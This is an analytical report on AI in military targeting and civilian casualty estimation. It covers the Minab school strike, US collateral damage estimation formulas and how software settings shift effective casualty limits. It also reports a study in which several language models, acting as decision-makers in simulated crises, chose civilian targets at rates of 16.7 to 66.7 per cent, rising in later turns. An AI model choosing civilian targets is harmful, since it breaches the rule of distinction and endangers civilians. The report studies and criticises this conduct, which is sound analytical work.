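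AI might also have prevented the strike. Human reviewers would normally have checked the targets in the last day or two before the strike, and could have requested a computer vision comparison of old and new images. Albergotti's sources did not know whether anyone did. Reviewers had to notice something odd before requesting the comparison, and an old file gave them little reason to ask. If the comparison ran automatically on every fixed target, no one would have to request it. After the attack, Palantir built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag anything that might disqualify it. These tools are promising, but connecting the analyst's 2019 note to the targeting database would not have required AI.

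The role of the campaign's speed is harder to assess. Officials cited by Bloomberg said the administration's order for an overwhelming opening assault left less time to finalise targets, and that the Pentagon had cut staff who worked on protecting civilians. Maven helped the military carry out the order quickly, but political leaders set the pace. It remains unknown whether Maven recommended or ranked the school that morning, whether Claude summarised any document about it, and what the last reviewer saw. The answers should be in the software's records if the Pentagon has kept them.

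### Language models tested on targeting

Drinkall's study examined more directly how language models choose targets. It tested three general-purpose models, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1, in 90 simulated crises across three regions. The models acted for nations and chose actions from a catalogue over several turns. Drinkall measured how often they chose civilian targets and targets with both civilian and military uses, and scored the civilian harm attached to the strikes they selected. This score, the *simulated non-combatant casualty value*, is named after the casualty cut-off but sets no threshold for approval.

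All three models chose civilian objects as targets, which violates the rule of distinction, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent. Llama 3.1 selected an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, nearly four times Gemini 2.5's 0.90. The average casualty value was 28.4 for Llama and 17.6 for Gemini. Across the study, the average casualty value rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, an increase that a test asking each model a single question would have missed.

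Drinkall concludes that choosing a model means choosing a level of legal and moral risk. The differences between models are large enough to support this, at least for these models in this game. Scale AI's Defense Llama, a military product for planning and generating courses of action, is a modified version of Llama 3. The poor result for its close relative therefore deserves attention, but Defense Llama may behave differently because its developers trained it further for military work.

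The study has other limits, some of which Drinkall states. Drinkall does not claim to predict how military versions of the models behave, and the three models tested are no longer new. The casualty values also depend on how many deaths Drinkall assigned to each action, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting deaths in a war. The most important limit is that the models acted as decision-makers, whereas in the best-supported account of Claude's use in Maven, it summarises documents for people. A closer test would give the model a long file on a military base, including one old note reporting that a building has become a school, and count how often the summary includes that information.

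## Estimating civilian casualties before a strike

Commanders normally rely on someone else's estimate of civilian harm when they check a strike against a casualty limit or judge whether the expected harm is excessive. In the American armed forces, trained analysts prepare this estimate using a standard procedure. For most of the procedure, they look for a way to hit the target that keeps civilians and civilian buildings out of range. They usually estimate casualties only if they cannot find one.

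The main public source is the 2015 instruction from the Joint Chiefs of Staff that also contained the rules on the casualty cut-off. It is version 01B of a document they first issued in February 2009 to replace a 2007 manual. The next version, 01C, is classified, according to Defense Daily. A syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) for a course that trains new analysts cites a later version, 01E, dated 31 July 2024. That version is probably restricted too, because the analysts need a secret clearance and must read the instruction before the course. The Pentagon told Defense Daily that it routinely updates the method, so today's thresholds and formula may differ from those of 2015.

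### The five questions

The Joint Chiefs reduce the method to five questions that staff must answer before an attack:

1. Has someone positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians, protected objects or serious environmental hazards within range of the weapon?
3. Could a different weapon, or a different way of using it, avoid the harm and still accomplish the mission?
4. If not, how many civilian casualties will the attack probably cause?
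5. Would the harm be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and do the rules of engagement require a higher authority to decide?

The analyst mainly works on questions two to four. Other people identify the target, but the analyst must confirm that they have done so and stop if they have not. The commander answers the last question, and the procedure includes no calculation for deciding whether the harm would be excessive.

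### The hazard radius

To answer the second question, the analyst draws a hazard area on an image of the target. Its size depends on the *collateral effects radius*, the distance at which the risk from the explosion falls below a set threshold. The analyst measures this radius outwards from the aiming point or, for a larger target, from the edge of the site. If a house, market or other civilian object is inside the area, the analyst must do a closer analysis.

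The radius allows for inaccuracy as well as for the power of the warhead. A weapon may land some distance from its aiming point, and the recorded coordinates may differ from the target's real position. For each of these errors, weapons specialists take the distance that covers 90 per cent of cases. They then combine the two:

total error = √(delivery error² + location error²)

Hypothetical errors of 6 and 8 metres give a total of √(36 + 64) = 10 metres. The specialists combine this figure with the reach of the warhead to get a radius, which they round up. The allowance is set so that roughly one weapon in ten will miss by more than that distance, even if nothing malfunctions.

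The radii are in tables that a joint technical group produces every year and keeps on a classified network. An outside investigator who obtained the file on a strike could check whether the analyst had followed the steps, but would need the table in use at the time to check whether the circle was the right size.

### The five levels

The procedure has five levels. At each of the first four, the analyst draws a radius and looks for civilian objects inside it. If there are none, the rating is "low" and the analysis normally stops. If there are some, the rating is "high" and the analyst goes on to a level with more restrictions on the weapon and, usually, a smaller radius.

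| Level | Weapon considered | What the radius is meant to prevent | Result of a low rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost any conventional weapon in the American inventory | Serious wounds to a person in the open | The unit may use almost any of them |
| 2 | Precision-guided weapons in general | The same | Precision-guided weapons only |
| 3 | A particular warhead and fuse | The same | That warhead, or sometimes one with a smaller radius |
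| 4 | A particular warhead, usually exploding underground or inside the target | Structural damage to nearby buildings | That warhead with the required fuse setting |
| 5 | The weapon chosen at the earlier levels | No new radius; the analyst estimates casualties | A commander with delegated authority may decide |

The Joint Chiefs call level 1 the most important and complex step. The analyst draws the first radius, confirms that the rules of engagement allow the attack, and checks whether civilians also use the target. The analyst also looks for anything that could release poison, radiation, fire or floodwater. Even the smallest building counts unless it is clearly uninhabitable, such as an animal pen. If the analyst has no image less than 90 days old, the commander must be told about the additional risk. Investigators of the Minab school strike could ask whether that rule was still in force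 in February 2026 and, if so, whether anyone warned the commander.

In an invented example of how the levels work, the target is a military radio post, and the nearest civilian building is about 50 metres from the aiming point. The level 1 radius is 500 metres, so the building is inside it. Restricting the attack to precision-guided weapons reduces the radius to 300 metres, and choosing a small warhead with a delayed fuse reduces it to 130 metres. At level 4 the radius is 60 metres, which still includes the building, so the analyst has to estimate casualties. If the building had been 80 metres away, the strike would have been rated "4 Low" and no estimate would have been required, so a strike file without one doesn't prove that someone skipped a step.

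The 2015 instruction approves five ways of reducing the danger, several of which involve a trade-off:

- *Delayed fuse.* The bomb explodes underground or inside the target building, which absorbs most of the fragments. An underground explosion still throws debris out of the crater.
- *Airburst fuse.* The weapon explodes above the ground. This protects buildings from much of the blast but spreads fragments over anyone outdoors.
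- *Direction of attack.* Most of the lethal effects go forward, so an aircraft can approach on a line parallel to nearby buildings or pointing away from them.
- *Shielding.* The analyst may take account of a wall, building or hill between the explosion and a civilian object.
- *Aiming point.* The unit aims at a different part of the target, provided that the attack will still have the desired effect.

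The Joint Chiefs recommend airburst fuses for artillery at level 4 because they assume that civilians will take cover indoors. If people are still in the street, these fuses put them in greater danger.

### What a low rating means

At levels 1 to 3, the chance of a serious wound must be below 10 per cent for a standing, unprotected person in a summer-weight uniform on open, rolling ground. A low rating therefore allows some risk. Like the French standard, this threshold limits the risk to each person, however many people are present.

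This makes some short descriptions of the method misleading. McNeal's *The U.S. Practice of Collateral Damage Estimation and Mitigation* refers to a less than 10 per cent probability of collateral damage from any pre-planned operation. But suppose 20 people are in a market just outside the radius, and each has a 10 per cent chance of a serious wound. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one is seriously wounded is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. The true figure would be lower, because the threshold is less than 10 per cent and the risk falls with distance. Even so, the analyst could rate this strike low without estimating any casualties.

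At level 4, the threshold concerns buildings instead of people. The reasoning is that a bomb exploding underground or inside its target sends out few fragments, so the main danger to people in neighbouring buildings is that the structure will collapse on them. The Joint Chiefs acknowledge that how well walls protect against fragments depends on their material, thickness and windows. They also note that nobody had characterised the effects of debris thrown by the blast, although operations had shown that it was a significant hazard to civilians.

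The instruction defines the level 4 threshold in two ways. One passage sets it at less than 1 per cent structural damage, but others set it at less than a 1 per cent *probability* of structural damage. If a blast were certain to damage half a per cent of a house's structure, the house would meet the first definition but not the second. The specialists who calculate the radii must have used one of these definitions, but it is unclear from the released text which.

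### The casualty formula

Some strikes go to level 5 whatever weapon the unit chooses, including strikes on *dual-use* targets, which serve civilians as well as the enemy, and on targets where the enemy is holding people as human shields. The Joint Chiefs require analysts to count shields who are there against their will, who do not know that the enemy is using them, or whose status is unclear. French doctrine, as CICDE set it out in 2014, explicitly leaves voluntary shields out of the estimate because it considers them to be taking a direct part in hostilities.

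For each civilian building or outdoor area affected, the analyst uses this formula:

casualty estimate = (affected square feet ÷ 1,000) × population density × casualty factor

The *affected square feet* are the floor area on all storeys, multiplied by the share of the building inside the radius. The analyst estimates that share by eye or with software and rounds it to the nearest 5 per cent.

The *population density* is the number of people per 1,000 square feet. It comes from a regional table with separate figures for day, night and special events such as religious holidays. The released instruction includes only a blank version of the table, which lists building types, from slum housing to stadiums, without any figures. Analysts may replace the standard figure with better information, for example from watching the building or from a commander on the ground. The result is valid only while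 that information remains current.

The *casualty factor* is the share of people in the affected area whom the analyst expects to become casualties. It can only be 1.0 or 0.25:

- For people in an outdoor civilian area, it is 1.0.
- For people in a nearby building, it is 1.0 if any part of the building is within the inner half of the radius, and 0.25 if the building reaches only the outer half.
- For people in the affected part of a dual-use target, it is 1.0.

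The analyst adds up the results for all the buildings and outdoor areas, then adds any human shields and any casualties that specialist agencies predict from chemical clouds or floods. The analyst rounds up to a whole number only after adding everything together, then compares the total with the cut-off value in the rules of engagement. The glossary defines casualties to include injured people, so an estimate of five can include injuries as well as deaths.

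### A worked case

Suppose the building near the radio post has two floors, each measuring 60 by 50 feet. Half of it is inside the 60-metre radius, and no part is within 30 metres of the aiming point, so the casualty factor is 0.25. The regional table gives 4 people per 1,000 square feet by day, when many residents are out, and 10 at night. The casualty cut-off is 5.

1. The total floor area is 60 × 50 × 2 = 6,000 square feet.
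2. The affected area is 6,000 × 0.5 = 3,000 square feet.
3. The daytime estimate is (3,000 ÷ 1,000) × 4 × 0.25 = 3.
4. The night-time estimate is (3,000 ÷ 1,000) × 10 × 0.25 = 7.5, which the analyst rounds up to 8.

The daytime estimate is within the cut-off but the night-time estimate is not, so the analyst rates the strike "5 Low" with the restriction "day attack only".

The formula predicts that 12 people will be in the affected half of the building by day and 30 at night, that a quarter of them will be killed or injured, and that there will be no casualties in the other half. If one corner of the building had been within 30 metres of the aiming point, the casualty factor would have been 1.0 instead of 0.25. With the same affected area, the estimates would have been 12 casualties by day and 30 at night. Both would have exceeded the cut-off, and the strike would have gone to a higher authority.

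If a shop next door added 1.3 casualties to the daytime estimate, the total would be 4.3. The analyst would round it up to 5, and the strike would still pass because an estimate equal to the cut-off counts as low.

The Joint Chiefs warn analysts never to present such an estimate as a precise "casualty count". Yet the standard result gives a whole number for each period, with no room for a range. Analysts must tell the commander what assumptions and uncertainties lie behind the measures they used to reduce the danger. They must also mark on the strike graphic whether they relied on observations of how people use the area. That note matters because a "3" based on two weeks of watching a building deserves more confidence than a "3" from a regional table.

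### What the estimate leaves out

The Joint Chiefs describe the estimate as conservative. This is fair for neighbouring buildings whose use the analyst knows. The specialists round the radii up and often base them on the least accurate guidance system for each warhead, and the density table uses standard maximum figures. But the instruction also lists things that the method does not account for, and several of them would make the real harm greater:

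- *Passers-by.* The method leaves out pedestrians, cars and other people whose presence nobody can reasonably predict. It does include predictable crowds, such as spectators at a football match.
- *Malfunctions.* Analysts assume that the weapon and its guidance system will work as designed and that the crew will not change how they deliver it. McNeal attributes 22 per cent of the cases in which collateral damage occurred to malfunctions.
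- *Secondary explosions.* The strike may set off ammunition or fuel, but the Joint Chiefs say that nobody can consistently predict the resulting damage.
- *Unusual ground.* The radii assume rolling terrain and soft soil. On flat, open ground the danger can extend significantly farther.
- *Ranging shots.* When an observer corrects artillery fire, the method does not account for the individual rounds fired to find the target.

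The formula excludes some harm for practical reasons. An analyst working the day before a strike cannot know which cars will be passing, and a guess might make the estimate less reliable. But a commander may forget what the number excludes. Proportionality concerns all the harm the attacker expects, whether or not the formula includes it. If drone video shows a bus stopping beside the target, the commander has to consider the passengers even though the written estimate is still 3.

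Harm that occurs later or farther away is also easy to miss, because the basic formula counts only people inside the radius and would leave out, for example, hospital patients who die because a strike cut off their electricity. The American method provides for separate studies of some wider dangers, such as toxic releases and floods. CICDE tells French planners to make a particular effort to estimate indirect consequences, and gives the example of a power plant that supplies a hospital.

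Whether an estimate counts the people inside a target as civilians depends heavily on how staff have classified the target. If they classify it as dual-use, the analyst counts the people inside as civilians unless intelligence shows otherwise. If they classify it as purely military, the analyst looks for civilians in the surrounding area instead. An estimate can therefore leave out the pupils of a school that staff have mistaken for a barracks.

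### The rougher version used in the field

Certified analysts normally make formal estimates in an operations centre. When a target may soon escape, a forward observer, a member of the aircrew or the controller directing the aircraft may instead make a *field* estimate, typically passing it on by voice. The Joint Chiefs call this a "degraded mode" that can increase the risk. The estimate should still use the standard tables, the approval chain should include a certified analyst, and someone should record the result for later review. Field estimates usually omit level 4, which can require slow work such as finding out how nearby buildings are constructed.

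Moving vehicles are harder to assess because the distance to civilians has to be estimated for when the weapon explodes, not when the commander approves the strike. One permitted method is to draw the radius around the buildings along the vehicle's likely route. If the crew are reasonably confident they will hit the vehicle outside all of these circles, they can rate the strike low. They have to allow for the weapon's flight time and for the vehicle speeding up or turning.

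Henry, a US Army captain, thinks these arrangements are inadequate. *The Emergence of Armed Drones and Today's Collateral Damage Problem*, his professional article for artillery officers, points out that the method's designers had fixed targets in mind and that American forces were then fighting relatively slow counter-insurgencies. In a fast strike, he says, personnel have to judge by eye how the hazard radius would look on a drone's video feed. He proposes displaying the radius on the live picture. He also doubts that staff could give each target the same attention in a large war without slowing the offensive or putting civilians in more danger.

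When time is short, a strike may go ahead without a fresh estimate of civilian casualties. In March 2017, a strike on a building in Mosul killed more than 100 civilians when the bomb set off Islamic State's explosives. Two snipers had been firing at Iraqi troops within 65 metres of the building. Planners did not make even an informal estimate just before the strike, according to military documents that Defense Daily examined. The general who approved the strike cited the immediate threat to the troops and earlier analysis suggesting that civilians were probably not inside. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for two days.

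John Emery, who has written about the ethics of these estimates, told Defense Daily that the United States had negligently killed the civilians by failing to make a proper estimate. He thought due care required the smallest possible bomb, even if it might not destroy the target. The officer in charge of strikes said versions of the bomb designed to cause less collateral damage were an option, but his team usually kept them for protected buildings such as schools, mosques and hospitals.

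A formal estimate might not have prevented the deaths. If analysts had treated the building as a home and used the standard density, their estimate would have been above zero. But the 2015 instruction let them replace the standard density with current intelligence, which in this case suggested few or no civilians. Either way, the formula would have left out the planted explosives. The bomb had a delayed fuse, which can protect people in neighbouring buildings but does little for people inside the target. The two days without video were a reason to distrust the earlier finding that the building was probably empty.

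### Software for the estimate

Analysts can do the whole procedure with tables and a worksheet, but they generally use software. The main program is DCiDE (Digital Precision Strike Suite Collateral Damage Estimation). According to a 2019 US Air Force document quoted by Defense Daily, the armed services had made DCiDE mandatory for analysing strikes with physical weapons.

DCiDE now works inside a larger program, the Digital Imagery Exploitation Engine. According to DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, staff can use this program to locate and describe a target, predict a weapon's effects on it, and measure its exact coordinates. DCiDE then supplies the collateral damage estimate and the safe distances for friendly troops, and the program sends the finished graphics to the relevant databases. Keeping these tasks together should reduce copying errors, but it also means that a mistake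 in the first step, such as outlining the wrong building, can carry through to the weapon choice, the hazard area and the casualty estimate without creating any visible inconsistency between them.

Central Command told Defense Daily that the method is "a deliberate process employed by trained analysts", not an algorithm, and that tools like DCiDE need direct input from those analysts. By this description, DCiDE is more like a calculator than software that proposes targets. A person still has to decide what a building is, whether civilians use it and which information about its occupants to trust. The Pentagon has published no evidence on whether the program reduces civilian casualties.

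In 2015, the Joint Chiefs considered some coarser satellite images, including those with a resolution of 5 or 10 metres, too inaccurate for automated estimates. They also warned that ordinary line-of-sight software may misjudge whether a wall will stop the effects of a weapon. Such an error matters because analysts leave shielded buildings out of the casualty estimate. The technical group that produces the radii must therefore approve any software that calculates shielding before it is used.

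Supporters of AI want to use software for the judgements about people as well as the arithmetic. Henry suggests that it could scan for passers-by, learn how people use an area and update the estimate continuously while a drone watches. This would fill a gap, because the formal method leaves passers-by out and a field estimate depends on someone noticing them. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a Palantir demonstration in Washington of software that combines several sources to check whether civilians are in or next to a proposed target. David Deptula, the retired general who criticised zero-casualty limits, told the magazine that in 2015 planners could wait more than 45 days for approval to strike a target in Syria. Software that made the checks faster and more accurate could help both the armed forces and civilians.

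However, a demonstration by the manufacturer does not show how often the software misses people. Cameras are better at finding people in the street than people sheltering in a basement, and in Mosul the weather had stopped the video altogether. A wrong answer would also go directly into the formula. In the worked case, software that reported the building as empty would change the night-time estimate from 8 to 0 and remove the "day attack only" restriction. Before accepting that zero, the officer would need to know whether the software had evidence that the residents had left or had no recent information about them.

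## How estimates and software settings shift the limit

Staff compare an estimate of civilian casualties with the cut-off in the rules of engagement. The estimate depends on tables, measurements and software settings that other people chose. If any of these change, commanders may approve strikes that harm more or fewer civilians, even though the cut-off stays the same. The *effective limit* is the expected civilian harm from strikes that pass the cut-off, after allowing for errors in the estimate.

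### Dividing the cut-off by the error

Call the cut-off N, and let k be the fraction of the true expected harm that the estimate captures. A strike passes if k times the true expected harm is no more than N, so the true expected harm can be as high as

effective limit = N ÷ k.

If the estimates capture only half of the harm, k is 0.5, and a cut-off of 5 allows strikes that can be expected to cause 5 ÷ 0.5 = 10 casualties. If they capture a quarter, the effective limit is 20. Estimates can also be too high. With k at 1.25, the effective limit is 4, and commanders have to refer some strikes that they were supposed to decide themselves.

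In practice k varies from strike to strike, so even estimates that are right on average allow more casualties than the limit is meant to permit. Suppose 100 strikes can each be expected to cause 8 casualties, and analysts estimate 4 for half of them and 12 for the rest. The average estimate is 8, which is correct. But with a cut-off of 5, only the 50 underestimated strikes pass. Their estimates add up to 200 casualties, while the strikes can be expected to cause 400.

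The real value of k for American strikes is not public, and the Pentagon may not know it either, since critics say it has not tested its estimates against results. Just Security's *Civilian Casualties*, which Larry Lewis co-wrote in 2018, accepted that the estimates could be too high or too low. But it argued that if the military's counts after strikes were generally too low, its estimates beforehand presumably were too. That inference is plausible but indirect, because the estimates come from density tables and weapons tests, not from counts of the dead.

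Undercounting casualties would make an underestimate harder to detect. Suppose the estimates for a group of strikes total 50, but the strikes cause 100 casualties, of which the military can confirm 40 from the air. Judged against its own records, the estimates would appear 25 per cent too high, although they were only half the true number. Lewis told Defense Daily of a "systematic problem" with strikes on buildings, which cause casualties that nobody anticipated during approval. This is an informed researcher's judgement, not a measurement, but it suggests that k is below 1 for such strikes.

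### One building, several answers

In the radio post example, half of a two-storey building with 6,000 square feet of floor space was inside the hazard radius. The night estimate was 8 civilian casualties, above the cut-off of 5, so a night strike did not pass. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

| Change | Calculation | Estimate | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 × 10 × 0.25 = 7.5 | 8 | No |
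| Density of 5 instead of 10 | 3 × 5 × 0.25 = 3.75 | 4 | Yes |
| Density of 20 instead of 10 | 3 × 20 × 0.25 = 15 | 15 | No |
| 30 per cent of the building affected instead of 50 | 1.8 × 10 × 0.25 = 4.5 | 5 | Yes |
| One floor recorded instead of two | 1.5 × 10 × 0.25 = 3.75 | 4 | Yes |
| A corner of the building in the inner half of the radius | 3 × 10 × 1.0 = 30 | 30 | No |
| Building recorded as shielded by a wall | Not counted | 0 | Yes |

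The strike passes at any density up to 5 ÷ (3 × 0.25), or about 6.7 people per 1,000 square feet. A density figure that is one third too low is therefore enough to bring the strike within the limit, and halving it is more than is needed. Near the limit, the result is just as sensitive to the affected share. Analysts round the share to the nearest 5 per cent, and lowering it from 35 to 30 per cent reduces the casualty estimate from 6 to 5.

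The casualty factor makes the largest jump. A one-metre difference in the measured distance can raise the estimate from 8 to 30, although the real danger to the residents does not increase that much over one metre.

Some of these inputs are facts that an analyst can get wrong, such as the number of floors, while others are choices that the 2015 instruction allows. At level 4, the hazard radius depends on how well nearby buildings resist blast, and the analyst may base it on the nearest building, the weakest one, or each building separately. The Joint Chiefs acknowledge that using a weaker building type can raise the casualty estimate and using a stronger type can lower it. In the worked case, the building is about 50 metres from the aiming point and the radius is 60 metres. If the analyst classed the building as a sturdier type with a radius of 45 metres, the building would fall outside the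 radius and the strike would be "4 Low", which requires no casualty estimate.

Shielding leaves similar room, because analysts may judge it by hand instead of using approved software.

Analysts have to make these judgements, and the method would be cruder without them. The Joint Chiefs require analysts to apply the chosen technique consistently, explain their assumptions when they brief the commander, and record them in the electronic target folder. An analyst under pressure to produce a passing estimate could still choose the lower option each time without clearly breaking a rule. No published figures show how often analysts use each option, so this remains a weakness in the method, not a documented abuse.

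### Old tables and default values

Each American regional command is responsible for its own area's density tables. The blank form in the 2015 instruction has a heading for the region where the table is valid, but no space for the date of the data. The date matters because people move during a war. In the worked case, the table gave 4 people per 1,000 square feet by day, the estimate was 3, and the strike passed. If displaced relatives have moved in and the true density is 8, the correct estimate is 3 × 8 × 0.25 = 6. The strike should then go to a higher authority, but it still passes if the old table is used.

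An old table can also make the limit stricter than intended. The standard densities are maximum figures, and if the residents have fled, the estimate will be too high.

The instruction sets defaults for cases where analysts lack information. If they cannot establish how people use a group of tents, they apply the population density for lower-class housing in a village or scattered rural settlement, which could be far too low for a crowded camp of displaced families. But they also treat canvas tents as outdoor areas, where they count everyone in the affected part as a casualty. Whether the two defaults together are cautious depends on the density figures, which are not public.

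Software gives defaults more influence, because a busy analyst is likely to leave a prefilled field unchanged. The worst default would treat "no information about residents" as "no residents". There is no evidence that DCiDE, the American estimation program, works this way. The Joint Chiefs have a rule for cemeteries that would guard against this error. If the estimate is zero, analysts should document the observations of how people use the place. Requiring the same for homes would make sense.

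### People whom the formula never counts

The casualty estimate leaves out anyone whom staff have mistaken for a fighter, and better density tables would not change that.

Suppose analysts have labelled a building as a barracks, but there is a 1 per cent chance that it is a school with 150 civilians inside, all of whom the strike would kill or injure. That chance adds 0.01 × 150 = 1.5 expected civilian casualties. The target file doesn't include them, so the strike would pass even if the limit were zero expected civilian casualties. In a campaign against 100 such buildings, the chance that at least one is a school is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

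The strike on the school in Minab is a documented case of this kind of error, although the Pentagon has not released the casualty estimate for it. Lowering the score at which software flags people can also raise the effective limit, even if the casualty cut-off stays the same.

### Running the estimate again

If the first estimate is too high, the Joint Chiefs tell the analyst to discuss other options with the weapons specialist. This step is one of the main benefits of the procedure, because a smaller bomb or a different fuse can spare people. But staff can also rerun the estimate with the same weapon and different assumptions, and they will then tend to keep a result that is mistakenly low.

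If each run has an independent 50 per cent chance of passing, three runs will all fail 12.5 per cent of the time (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5), so a strike that needs only one passing run will pass 87.5 per cent of the time. Even if each run has only a 20 per cent chance, ten runs will produce at least one pass about 89 per cent of the time.

Real runs are rarely independent. If every run uses the same outdated density table, they all share its error, and repeating them does little to produce a lower estimate. The risk that repetition will produce a misleadingly low estimate is greater when several analysts make separate judgements, or when staff use a language model whose answers vary between attempts. With fast software, extra runs take almost no effort. No published evidence shows that staff repeat runs to get a low estimate, and an outsider could detect the practice only if the program saved the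 runs that exceeded the limit.

The American rules contain a milder version of this problem, since a strike can meet the limit using the lowest of its day, night and special-event estimates. This usually protects civilians, because the number of people present does vary between those times. But the lowest of three uncertain estimates is the one most likely to be too low, so the observations behind it deserve the closest look.

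### One limit and many strikes

A cut-off for each strike does not limit the total. If each strike has 3 expected casualties, every strike passes a cut-off of 5, but 10 strikes a day mean 30 expected casualties and 100 strikes a day mean 300. If the estimates capture only half of the harm, the total for 100 strikes is 600.

Software that finds targets faster can raise the civilian toll even if no single strike becomes more dangerous. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the 2026 campaign against Iran. The casualty estimates for those strikes are not public, but an average of 0.3 civilian casualties per target would have meant more than 300 expected casualties that day.

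The American procedure sometimes does not add up risks even within one target. If a site has three aiming points, rated "2 Low", "3 Low" and "4 Low", the Joint Chiefs rate the whole site "4 Low", the highest of the three. Each bomb leaves some risk to people nearby, but this rating does not show that there are three bombs.

Defenders can reply that the proportionality rule applies to each attack, and that more strikes may also bring more military advantage or a shorter war. That is a fair point if commanders count casualties and military advantage over the same strikes. But American policy has allowed them to count advantages from related operations. If they weigh the advantage of the whole campaign against the casualties of one strike, almost any strike will look proportionate.

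*Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper on moral responsibility in teams of people and AI, draws on Neta Crawford's idea of *systemic* collateral damage, which is harm caused by an organisation's rules, procedures and training. Crawford thinks changing these could save many civilians. The paper adds that AI can systematically reduce such harm or increase it, for instance by making people reason less carefully about each target. On this view, whoever decides how many targets the software should propose each day shares responsibility for the total harm.

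### How a rule about referral becomes permission

With a cut-off of 30, a strike with an estimate of 30 casualties would be rated "5 Low", which could easily be read as meaning that the danger is low. But the Joint Chiefs warn that commanders take on "significant risk of collateral damage" whenever a strike reaches level 5.

A screen could make the misunderstanding worse. Suppose a program shows estimates of 5 or less in green and higher ones in red. An estimate of 5 then looks the same as 0 and the opposite of 6. The cut-off only determines who decides on a strike, but green suggests approval.

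This colour scheme is invented, but people can make the same mistake without a screen, as the drone team reportedly did with its limit of 10. A plainer display would replace the colours with "local commander may decide" or "refer to higher authority", and show the estimate and its main assumptions beside those words.

### Proportionality as a score

Some researchers want software to go further and help assess whether the harm would be excessive. The simplest way is to subtract:

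score = military advantage − (w × expected civilian casualties).

Here w is the number of points of military advantage that one civilian casualty cancels out. Suppose a headquarters is worth 20 points and the strike is expected to cause 8 casualties. The strike looks proportionate if w is 2, because the score is 20 − 16 = 4, but not if w is 3, because the score is 20 − 24 = −4. Choosing w is a moral judgment, and leaving it out of the formula is the same as setting it to 1. Giving the headquarters 30 points instead of 20 would have the same effect as lowering w.

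Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, simulate a proportionality assessment by an operator and an AI system. In their invented case, a cyber attack would shut down air defences in a coastal city for an hour but could also cut hospital data links. The simulated proportionality score is positive for only 44 per cent of the one-hour planning period, or about 26 minutes. They treat this as failing the legal test and conclude that the attackers must delay, replan or abort.

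The paper does not print the formula for the score, so a reader cannot find the exchange rate between harm and advantage. Nor does it give the percentage that would have been enough, and the law contains no such percentage. The weights it does print determine how much authority the AI system receives: 0.45 for the operator's trust, 0.35 for shared awareness of the situation, and 0.25, subtracted, for uncertainty. With the starting values, the rate of change is

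(0.45 × 0.40) + (0.35 × 0.25) − (0.25 × 0.35) = 0.18,

so the system's authority rises. The stated policy is that authority must fall whenever uncertainty jumps. But on these figures, uncertainty would have to roughly triple, from 0.35 to 1.07, before authority stopped rising. In the simulation, authority falls only after trust collapses.

These weights affect the legal result because military advantage in the model depends partly on the system's authority. When the operators withdraw authority, the advantage drops below zero and the score falls too. This is defensible because a team that delegates more may act faster and achieve more. But it means that a setting for trust in software can change whether an attack seems proportionate, even when the target and the civilians are the same.

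In *Collateral Damage Assessment Model for AI System Target Engagement in Military Operations*, Maathuis and Cools (2025) present a second model, which applies written rules to attacks on an enemy's AI systems. One rule raises an alert if the quality score of the target's data is 0.5 or lower and the attack would cause collateral damage. Another calls for measures to reduce the harm if its probability is at least 0.75 and its severity is "Severe". In the test case the probability is 0.81, so this rule applies, and the attackers might delay until they can separate civilian systems from the target.

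The second rule would not apply at a probability of 0.74, however many people depended on those systems. The paper gives no reason for choosing 0.75 as the threshold. Read literally, the rule also requires the exact label "Severe", so it might not apply to harm with a worse label, such as "catastrophic". The printed rules do not weigh harm against advantage, but deciding how likely severe harm must be before anyone has to act on it is also a moral choice.

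Both models are academic prototypes that their designers tested on invented cases. They show where such choices can end up, but not what any armed force does.

A language model may have no explicit weight for civilian harm that people can inspect. The models Drinkall tested differed in how much civilian harm they allowed, so a headquarters could change the harm in the plans it receives by switching models, without changing any rules.

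### The case for software

Human analysts and commanders also make assumptions, usually without writing them down. A commander who judges proportionality by experience still weighs civilian harm against military advantage at some rate, but nobody can inspect that rate. Software can save every input and apply the same rule to each strike. Maathuis and Cools point out that a reviewer can trace which values triggered their second rule. This traceability also makes the rule's faults easy to find.

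Defenders of the American method add that critics often underrate it. McNeal's *Guest Post* describes a disconnect between what commentators say about targeting and the rigorous steps the military follows. Just Security's *Avoiding collateral damage on the battlefield*, written by people who have served in military operations, also defends the process but accepts that perspective can bias both sides. Rigorous steps do not make an old density table accurate, but they do let an investigator who has the inputs repeat the calculation and find the error.

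Consistency can also spread errors. When fifty analysts separately guess a district's population density, some will guess too high and others too low, but a wrong figure in a shared program skews the estimate for every strike there in the same direction. Once someone finds the error, though, correcting it fixes every later estimate, which is much faster than retraining fifty people. *Civilian Casualties* also suggests using machine learning to improve the estimates. It notes that the military puts fewer resources into learning where civilians are than into identifying fighters, so a better model would first need better data about civilians.

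These advantages exist only if the program keeps the records and somebody reads them. Assaad and Dorsey say that developers rarely build safeguards for proportionality and collateral damage estimation into military AI, and that doing so may not be technically possible. This is a good reason to doubt claims that a program can judge proportionality, but it doesn't rule out controlling the settings, which mostly requires ordinary record-keeping.

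### Controls on settings

Every casualty estimate should have a version history that records the date of the density table, the edition of the radius tables, the software version and any values the analyst changed by hand. The history should also list earlier runs for the same target and explain what changed between them. Analysts have good reason to run an estimate again when they have a new weapon or observation, but not when they are merely disappointed with the result. The Pentagon already does part of this, since the Joint Chiefs announce new radius tables by official message.

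Changes to these settings also need approval from someone with the authority to change the cut-off. Halving the densities in a table has the same effect on the affected buildings as doubling the cut-off from 5 to 10. If only the defense secretary may double the cut-off, a contractor should not be able to do the equivalent in a software update. Before approving an update, officials could rerun the last 100 estimates with the new settings. If 20 strikes that previously went to a higher authority would no longer have to, whoever set the cut-off should see that figure and decide whether to accept it.

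Sign-off must not stop staff from using urgent information. An analyst who learns that families have moved into a building should be able to raise the estimate at once. A reasonable rule would let staff make an estimate more cautious immediately but require approval before they loosen a general setting.

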